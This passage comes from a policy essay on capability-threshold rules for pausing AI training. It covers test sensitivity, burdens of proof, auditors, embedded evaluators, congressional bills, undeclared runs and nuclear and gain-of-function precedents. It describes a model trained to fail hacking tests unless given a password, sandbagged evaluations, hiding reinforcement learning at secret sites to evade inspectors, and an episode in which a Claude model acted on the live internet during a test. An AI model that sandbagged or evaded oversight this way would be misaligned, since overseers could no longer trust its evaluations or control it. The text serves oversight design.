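|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at every level | Found after 0.5 steps on average, almost never missed | Found after 1.5 steps, missed just under 10% of the time |
| Sensitivity collapses above level 6 | Found after just under 0.5 steps, missed about 10% of the time | Found after 1.27 steps, missed 40% of the time |

The average delay in the bottom right corner is shorter than in the row above only because it leaves out the crossings that nobody finds. If a step of progress takes six months, testers using the weaker tests find a forbidden model about eight or nine months late, when they find it at all. If the threshold lies in the range where the tests have become insensitive, testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with the better tests. The threshold for automated AI research is now in a similar position, because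 it is higher than the level companies can still usefully test.

The numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues tried to apply their model to published evaluations and found it hard to work out how sensitive real tests are. They also assume that tests never raise a false alarm, which the biology quizzes make doubtful. Their advice is still useful. They suggest that testers divide their money between tests slightly harder than current models can pass and tests of much more severe abilities. Testers need the first kind to see a model approaching the threshold, and the second to have a sensitive test ready when it gets there. Building the harder tests late costs more, because the testers have less time and less idea of how fast danger is growing.

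### "Not ruled out" as a working standard

Because of this doubt, Anthropic's old policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. In early 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. In May it could not determine this for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company might remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

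The burden of acting on this doubt was fairly small. The company tightened security around the model's weights and added software that screens conversations for weapons-related content, which used a moderate amount of extra computing. Customers with harmless questions sometimes got refusals. These refusals became a bigger problem with later models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August 2026 that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work.

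Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, objects that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4 at the time. Outsiders therefore could not check what it had ruled out. Any rule that depends on ruling out a level needs a written threshold for that level first.

The doubt has persisted as models have improved. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help novices make known weapons. As with earlier models, it assumed that it could. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which is replacing the rare experts that someone would need to develop a new weapon. It still restricted access to some biology research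 as a precaution. Its reasons for deciding that the model fell short were that it rarely had new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misreported what published studies had found. Testers observed these failures, so better elicitation could overturn them, though Anthropic found that the weakness in generating ideas persisted even after determined effort.

OpenAI acted on a similar doubt when it tightened security around Astra before confirming the model's hacking ability.

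### Two burdens of proof for a pause

A pause law could require a developer to stop training when testers show that its model has the forbidden ability, or to stop unless they have ruled that ability out.

The law would need to say what chance of danger counts as "excluded", because failing every test doesn't reduce the chance that a model is over the line to zero. Suppose officials think, before testing, that a new model has a 30% chance of being over the line, and the model then fails every test. If such tests miss one dangerous model in ten, the chance that this one is over the line falls to about 4%. If they miss four in ten, it falls only to about 15%. A law that tolerated a 5% chance would clear the model in the first case and stop it in the second, even though the test results were the same. The law would have to set standards for the tests as well as for the scores.

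Applied to models that companies have already released, with no exception for safeguards, the two standards give these results:

| Model and ability | What the company concluded | Stop when shown | Stop unless excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, helping novices make known weapons | Below the threshold | Continue | Continue |
| Claude Opus 4, same ability | Not determined | Continue | Stop in May 2025 |
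| Claude Mythos 5.1, same ability | Treated as over, without full confidence | Disputable | Stop |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, replacing rare weapons experts | Below, with some uncertainty | Continue | Depends on the certainty required |
| OpenAI's Astra, hacking well-defended systems unaided | Not ruled out on August 7, 2026, confirmed on September 1 | Stop on September 1 | Stop on August 7 |

For hacking, a precautionary rule would have made OpenAI stop 25 days earlier, and the confirmation shows that the earlier stop would have been justified.

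For biology, the choice makes a difference of more than 18 months. A rule that required developers to rule out the danger would have stopped Anthropic from building any model stronger than Opus 4, although nobody had demonstrated the danger, even in the randomised trial with novices. The public would not have Claude Fable 5.2, which formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic would not have built Mythos Preview either, so the rule would also have prevented that model's leap in hacking ability.

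A rule that required proof of a dangerous capability before a pause might stop developers too late or never. In biology, the proof might come only when somebody attempts an attack.

A legislator could use a short hold as a compromise. A developer that couldn't exclude the ability would have to stop for, say, 60 days while testers used large token budgets, fine-tuned the model for the task and ran more realistic trials. That would have been more than enough time to settle Astra's case, but Anthropic still had no clear answer about Opus 4 after more than nine months. Lawmakers would therefore also have to decide whether a developer may resume if the question is still open when the hold expires. For hacking, they could reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer, because a developer with a harmless model can usually prove it fairly quickly. For biology, putting the burden on the developer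 would stop almost every frontier model, while putting it on the regulator might stop none.

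## Who must test what to confirm compliance

Whichever side has the burden of proof, one side must run the tests and the other needs a reason to trust the results. Compliance is harder to confirm for a rule on training than for a rule on products, because a training rule covers every model a company holds, including partly trained models and models it will never release.

### The verifier's list

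To confirm that a company had kept to a capability rule, a verifier would need to know about six things.

| What to examine | Who could test it | When | Access needed | What a clean result would prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | The company, an outside group or a public agency | Before staff or customers use them | The model with safeguards off, a large token budget, permission to fine-tune | This version lacked the ability under these tests |
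| Checkpoints | Evaluators working inside the company | At set steps in compute, and every few days during reinforcement learning | Saved weights and a quick round of post-training | The run had not crossed the line by that date |
| Later post-trained versions | The same evaluators | After each substantial update | The new weights and a list of what changed | The update did not add the ability |
| Models used only inside the company | Embedded evaluators or government staff | Before employees put them to work | Internal systems, records of every training job, interviews with staff | No model that the testers knew about was over the line |
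| Forecasts for planned runs | Outside forecasters or the regulator | Before training starts | Scores of the small models, the training recipe, the planned compute | A crossing looked unlikely if the company kept to its plan |
| Runs nobody declared | Nobody can test them, so officials must look for the chips | All the time | Chip sales records, electricity use, entry to data centres | No large cluster that officials track was doing unexplained work |

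The proof in the last column gets weaker further down the table, and even the first row proves less than it seems to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside checks on AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. It proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops holding. Under a capability rule, a certificate would therefore name the exact weights, tools and token budget, and expire as soon as the company trained the model further.

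If evaluators tested the invented company's model every three days during its six weeks of reinforcement learning, they would examine 14 checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of up to $700,000 for 600 long attempts at one task, full tests of all 14 could cost nearly $10 million per task. In practice, they would run cheap tests on most checkpoints and save the expensive ones for checkpoints whose step-by-step scores were rising.

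Models that stay inside the company pose a different problem, since outsiders don't know they exist. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute complained in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models (ARI 2026). A verifier would need to check the company's list of models against records of what the company's chips had been doing.

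### Why a low score from the developer is weak evidence

Developers normally want high scores, because a good result on a programming test attracts customers. Even a frightening result can look like advertising, and Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype. A rule that forbids models above a capability threshold gives developers a reason to want low scores instead, because a model just under the threshold is legal and may be worth billions.

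Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions only while the test was running. Regulators saw clean results for years, until researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

An AI developer could make a model look less capable without cheating openly. It could set a token budget too small for a long attack, skip fine-tuning, or test the version that refuses most often. The developer could give an innocent reason for each choice, usually cost, yet each can greatly change the result. When AISI raised the token budget, the same models completed tasks seven times as long. A dishonest developer could also train its model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers have built such models as an experiment, and fine-tuning on a few good examples usually restored the hidden skill. Outside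 testers therefore need permission to fine-tune the model as well as to ask it questions.

In the earlier example, when careful tests found no dangerous capability, the chance that the model was over the line fell from 30% to about 4%. If the developer ran the tests halfheartedly and would miss six in ten dangerous models, the chance would fall only to about 20%.

A high score reported by a developer is much better evidence than a low one, because reporting it goes against the developer's own interest. A regulator could accept without checking a developer's report that its model is above the threshold, and treat a report that the model is below the threshold as a reason to send testers.

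Company teams reported dangerous abilities in Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, but neither finding forced the company to give up its model. Under a flat ban, the finding about Astra would have ended the project. Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold even when the only consequence was a voluntary pause, so the good record of 2026 is weak evidence of how company teams would behave under a ban.

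Regulators need the developer's help with testing, since its staff know best which tools and prompts the model works well with. They could let the company run many of the tests itself while outsiders choose the model version, set the testing budget and repeat a random sample of the tests. The law would also have to make the tests compulsory, or a company that benefits from not knowing what its model can do could stop testing.

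### What outside testers have done so far

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of what outsiders can add, but it took place after the damage, and a capability rule needs someone to test beforehand. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer does allow more access, it usually does so through a private contract and has a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what the testers may publish.

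AISI has more money and its own simulated networks, and it has produced some of the most useful results in the field. But it depends on companies to give it the models, and it can't stop a company from training one. It has also had its own accident, when a Claude model acted on the live internet during a test. A public agency that tests for dangerous abilities needs containment as good as the companies', and a rule that sent every frontier model to one agency would concentrate the risk there.

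#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He named METR as an example of a group that could provide them. The evaluators' job is to check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

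Evaluators inside the company are best placed to fill the middle rows of the table. They can see a training job start, ask an engineer what it is for, and notice that staff are using a model that isn't on the list. But the role Amodei describes doesn't include stopping a run, and a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The precedent is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, by the Fed's count, and they had not made it fix the problems in time. Supervisors need the authority to order fixes and the willingness to use it.

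#### Licensed auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine AI companies roughly as accountants examine company finances. The auditors would see confidential material, including training processes, compute allocation and records of decisions, and would publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released.

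The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less reliant on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. This is a serious limitation for a capability rule, which gives the company a strong reason to deceive its auditors.

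Auditors also have their own incentives, especially when the company they examine pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't look for a lenient auditor. They would also impose waiting periods on people moving between audit jobs and the industry, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They propose an accreditation scheme to license auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke licences, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of American listed companies. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR. They know from experience how little access testers usually get, and some of them would also gain from demand for audits.

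#### Inspectors from a rival state

An international capability rule would need testers whom rival governments trust, but inspectors from a rival state have no track record in AI for governments to judge them by. Amodei applauds the steps the United States and China have taken towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but each government would choose what to report.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Counting takes a short visit, but to test a model for hacking ability, inspectors would have to use it for days or weeks. If they found that it could hack well, they would leave with working attacks and a good idea of how to get more. A government would be reluctant to let a rival gain these, even if the model's weights never left the building.

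### Where the rules stood in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

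1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

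The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

In December each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The parties also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor.

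The auditor's task under the accord is also too narrow for a capability rule, because the auditor judges only whether a company's controls work. An honest auditor would give a good report to a company with excellent monitoring, even if its model were far beyond any threshold. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September objected that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

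#### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in who tests the models and how early.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block | How far it reaches |
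|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the new regulator | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing a licence | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Tests come before internal use as well as release, and models must meet government standards |

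Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was among the most promising ideas he had heard. His bill, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies the main check when a model is released. A company could therefore train a model past the dangerous capability threshold and use it for its own research without asking for approval, unless the regulator intervened another way.

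The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a capability rule on training. Its tests cover even models meant only for a company's own staff. It would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Officials could therefore limit either capability growth or inputs, the two approaches that divide the pacing debate. To limit capability growth, they would need a measure of ability that companies could not easily dispute, and models are nearing the maximum scores on the tests now available.

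The bill's emergency power would be available almost immediately, but the standard for using it is strict. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that has just crossed a threshold inside a secure building may not meet that description. Most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, about as long as the fortyfold safety margin in the earlier example would last.

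None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored and Trahan cosponsored, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have scaled its duties to the developer's size and required independent audits. Obernolte has not joined the revised version, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current three. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

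Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which sets thresholds in dollars and deaths. In October, Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Amodei's November essay, which calls for testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block training, seems to take a stronger position than the draft.

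### Runs that nobody declares

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how much undeclared work can matter. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the agency was inspecting. After the war, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, and governments agreed to them in 1997.

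Officials cannot test the hacking ability of a model they don't know exists, but they can look for the chips and electricity needed to train it. Enforcing a pause defined by capability would therefore still require counting chips, even if the law never mentioned compute.

They would also have to count carefully, because a company could cheat by hiding only the last part of training. The invented company's model reached the dangerous capability level only during reinforcement learning, which used a tenth as much compute as the first run. The company could declare the first run, let inspectors test the resulting model, then copy the weights to a secret site and continue training there. The table shows how long the secret training would take, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

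| Hidden chips | Power draw | Time to repeat the whole project | Time to repeat only the reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 13 weeks | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 2.5 years | 12 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 25 years | 2.3 years |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 1,600 years | 145 years |

A secret site drawing 140 megawatts would be hard to hide from anyone with satellite images and the electricity company's records. A 14-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre, since many draw that much. The operator could also spread the chips over several buildings, because much of reinforcement learning consists of separate practice attempts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep 16 chips unmonitored, the number in the last row, but these would be useless for secret training. Better methods would shorten all the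 longer times in the table.

Large companies could instead hide the work among their declared chips. Even if auditors reduced the error in a company's compute accounts to 6%, as Larsen and Dean hope, a company with a million chips could hide the use of 60,000 of them, enough to repeat the reinforcement learning in two weeks.

Chip tracking is not yet reliable enough to reveal a secret training run. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. He had earlier told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes. If the seller's count for a single customer is in doubt, a government can't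 be confident that it would notice 10,000 chips missing from the world's supply. Whistleblowers may remain the most likely way to find a secret run, because a project of that size depends on dozens of skilled people keeping quiet.

### Testing a model without taking its weights

Developers will resist any test that requires them to hand over the weights, since whoever has a copy can remove the safeguards and train the model further. Several methods would let outsiders test a model without having its weights, but some are much closer to being ready than others.

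The simplest arrangement is for testers to use the model remotely or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Outside groups already work like this. Brundage and colleagues add methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest newer methods, such as having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share. However, because the developer controls the machines, it could connect the testers to a weaker model, and they might never know.

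A hash, the short code that annawang's proposal uses to identify a checkpoint, helps with this only if the testers can confirm that the model they are testing has that code. Secure enclaves are meant to let them do so. An enclave is a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and the chip can sign a statement of what ran inside it. The developer would load its encrypted weights, the testers would load their encrypted questions, and only the scores would come out. The developer wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train its model to do badly on them.

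Recent Nvidia data-centre chips include such features, and cloud companies sell access to them, so the basic technology exists, but two problems remain. First, a hacking test needs a simulated network for the model to attack, and that whole network would have to run inside the sealed area or exchange data with it securely. Second, everyone involved must trust the company that made the chip. An American regulator testing an American developer might accept that, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust an American chip's signature, as would an American inspector with a Chinese chip.

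A verifier could also check that a declared model came from the declared training run. The developer would keep a log of the run, including the data and regular checkpoints, and inspectors would rerun short, randomly chosen stretches to see whether they arrived at the next checkpoint. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, rerunning about 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a log of 10,000 stretches, that is 3% of the training. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors must allow small mismatches, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that allowance.

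In theory, zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust hardware. They let a developer show that a model with a given hash produced a given answer without revealing anything else about the model. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and researchers have managed it only for models much smaller than frontier ones. At one minute per token, proving a single attempt at AISI's network attack that used the full budget of 100 million tokens would take one machine 190 years.

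Brundage and colleagues want frontier companies to start piloting the two highest assurance levels now so that the methods are ready when needed. Experience with arms control suggests that working equipment would solve only part of the problem between rival states. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything else to inspectors. The two governments never used them.

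## When a finished model turns out to be over the line

Suppose the verifiers correctly report in week 21 that the invented company's model can break into well-defended systems unaided, a capability the law forbids. The company had honestly forecast a weaker model and was unknowingly in breach for five weeks. The government now has to decide what to do with the model and whether to punish the company. It should make these decisions separately, because a model can be too dangerous for anyone to have even if the company is not to blame.

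### What to do with the model

The obvious remedy is to make the company delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app maker, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But the invented company's pre-trained model was legal, so the company would presumably keep it, along with the code and practice tasks used to train it past the line. With all 100,000 of its chips, it could then repeat the reinforcement learning in eight days.

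| Remedy | Theft | Use inside the company | Building it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | No risk, if the company finds every copy | Ends | Eight days of computing |
| Seal the model in encrypted storage | Small risk, if a thief would need keys from several organisations | Ends unless the key holders agree | Eight days, or no time at all if the keys come together |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The checkpoint is still worth stealing | Staff may use the weaker model | A few days of training |
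| Allow study but no other use | The risk remains while the model is running | Only testers use it, though a test can go wrong | Researchers learn more about how the ability arose |
| Halt similar models elsewhere | No change for this model | No change | Rivals cannot reproduce it during the halt |

Halting similar models, the central feature of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, protects against rivals who are about to develop the same dangerous capability. It does nothing about the model that prompted the halt, so a government would have to combine it with one of the other remedies.

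Returning to an earlier checkpoint seems like the mildest option. With 14 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, one every three days, testers could find the last legal one in four rounds of tests by starting with the middle one and moving earlier or later depending on the result. This only works if the ability rose steadily and the tests are sensitive enough. The order would also have to limit further training, because the last legal checkpoint would be at most three days of training away from another breach.

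Officials can unseal a model if the finding turns out to be wrong or researchers later want to study it, whereas deletion would destroy both the evidence and the best material for safety work. But a sealed model needs guarding for as long as it exists, and a future government or owner might decide to open it.

None of these remedies undoes what the model did before anyone knew it was over the line. In five weeks, employees might have used it to write software, design experiments or generate training data for the next model. To undo that, the company would need a record of everything the model produced and would have to be willing to throw away good work. If it had published the weights, no order could recover them.

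In August 2026, OpenAI used a mixture of these remedies for Astra. OpenAI says it kept the model, encrypted its weights more strongly, isolated the systems it ran on, and suspended internal work with it that did not meet the new security standard. It moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first. It also began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These measures reduce the risks of theft and accident, but the company still has the model and everything it learned in making it.

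### A stop that starts too late

In December 2025, eight months before Astra, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised OpenAI's policy on this point. Reviewers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company would stop work if it could not put the necessary protections in place. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score of 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

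Reviewers marked OpenAI down because its promise to "halt further development" applies only once a model has passed the Critical threshold. A model could therefore have Critical abilities, without adequate protection, until somebody detected them. The reviewers wanted a credible plan for pausing before such abilities appear, and a procedure for withdrawing a model already in use. They also objected that the company could resume development after specifying safeguards, without showing that the safeguards worked.

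The criticism is slightly too harsh. OpenAI's framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and lets the company's safety advisers order deeper tests of a model that seems to be getting close. In August OpenAI acted on Astra without waiting for proof, though the model already existed by then.

The timing of the safeguards supports the reviewers more clearly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified what it would do at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later, it was rewriting the framework when it already had a model that might be Critical. A safety margin, or a ban on training models forecast to cross the line, would make developers stop earlier.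 Neither would prevent every surprise, so a law still needs a rule for finished models that turn out to be over the line.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers could only predict yields approximately. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a device that physicists expect to yield 145 kilotons but that turns out to be stronger.

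The other side then had to measure the explosion from thousands of kilometres away. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how American analysts did it. They began with P waves, the fastest seismic waves, and calculated a magnitude from the recordings:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the largest movement of the ground, T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and C corrects for distance. Analysts averaged the magnitudes from many stations and converted the result into a yield, q, using

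m = a + b log q + bias

Analysts had worked out a and b from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The bias term allows for differences in the rock. Under Nevada the rock is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan sits on cold, old rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. A 1965 American test in Alaska had already shown how large the error could be. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but analysts using the Nevada formula estimated 300.

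Even with the right correction, analysts put the remaining error at a factor of two, so for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

#### Accusations based on an error

When the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the limit in 1976, US Air Force monitors reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. A year later the monitors' own scientific panel agreed that the figures needed a bias correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested so that the United States would be unlikely to miss a real violation. The smaller correction also made legal tests near the limit look illegal, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

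The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cited alleged Soviet violations as an argument against the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the accusations came from ignoring the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached much the same view in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, as did about as many American tests when analysts measured them in the same way. This would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit and obeying it, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will read slightly high.

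Officials also misused the error range. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, as if the uncertainty left room to cheat. But a 300-kiloton test would read as 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and the chance of three such tests all reading that low is about 1 in 64,000.

In 1988 the United States was embarrassed in turn when Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch Americans measure a test. The Americans used Washington's preferred on-site method, in which the shock wave crushes a cable placed beside the bomb, and got a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The State Department announced that the test had complied. Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons.

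#### The "whoops" clause

The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty expected honest mistakes, and the Soviet side raised the matter in 1974. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, prints the understanding that followed. One or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

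This leniency mattered to weapon designers because yields are hard to predict. In a hypothetical case where real yields typically differ from predictions by about 10%, a country that aimed at 140 kilotons would exceed the 150-kiloton limit in about one test in four. To cut that to one in 35, it would have to aim at 125. The United States held about 16 tests a year under the treaty, though many were far below the limit. The understanding let its designers work close to the limit without every overshoot causing a diplomatic crisis.

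The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on stronger checks. Each side could use the on-site method for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors for any above 35. A test's planned yield therefore determined how closely the other side could monitor it, but compliance depended on the actual yield. A capability rule could similarly base monitoring on a model's forecast capabilities and judge compliance by its measured capabilities.

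The treaty's start date is a less encouraging precedent. Both countries were free to test larger weapons until spring 1976, and both did. A director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that those tests had supplied enough data to certify the yields of several new warheads. A law that announced a capability threshold a year or two before it took effect would give AI developers a similar reason to hurry.

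### Experiments that might make a virus worse

Biologists face a similar problem, except that the dangerous things they create can reproduce. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, several safety incidents at government laboratories had prompted officials to rethink the risks. Under the wording published by HHS, the US health department, the pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that officials could "reasonably anticipate" would make them more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

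The test therefore applied to proposals, so a scientist who planned a harmless experiment had not broken the rule if the virus unexpectedly became more dangerous. Officials had to judge what was foreseeable for each project. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since exempted ten.

The foresight test can't settle whether researchers reported a result, as one case shows. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, for experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. They accepted that it did not, but set a capability threshold. If any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH at once. US officials later concluded that hybrids had passed this limit in mice and that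 EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth disputed this, and in January 2025 the health department barred it from federal funding for five years. The hybrids were too different from the pandemic virus to have caused Covid-19.

CRS, the research service of Congress, wrote that the pause affected a small part of federal research and that officials aimed to finish the new policy in less than a year. The policy took more than three years. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each project that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that funders had no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated", a phrase carried over from the pause. A broader policy was about to take effect in May 2025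 when President Trump ordered a new one.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* covers the announcement of the new policy, which appeared in summer 2026. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the details. The government now refuses to fund seven kinds of work, including experiments that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. The rules seem to cover every pathogen. An independent board replaces review by the funding agencies, and offenders can lose federal life-science funding for five years.

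Scientists complain that they often cannot tell beforehand whether an experiment would break the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain suspended. When penalties are severe and forecasts are vague, careful people avoid work that nobody meant to forbid.

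### What remains afterwards

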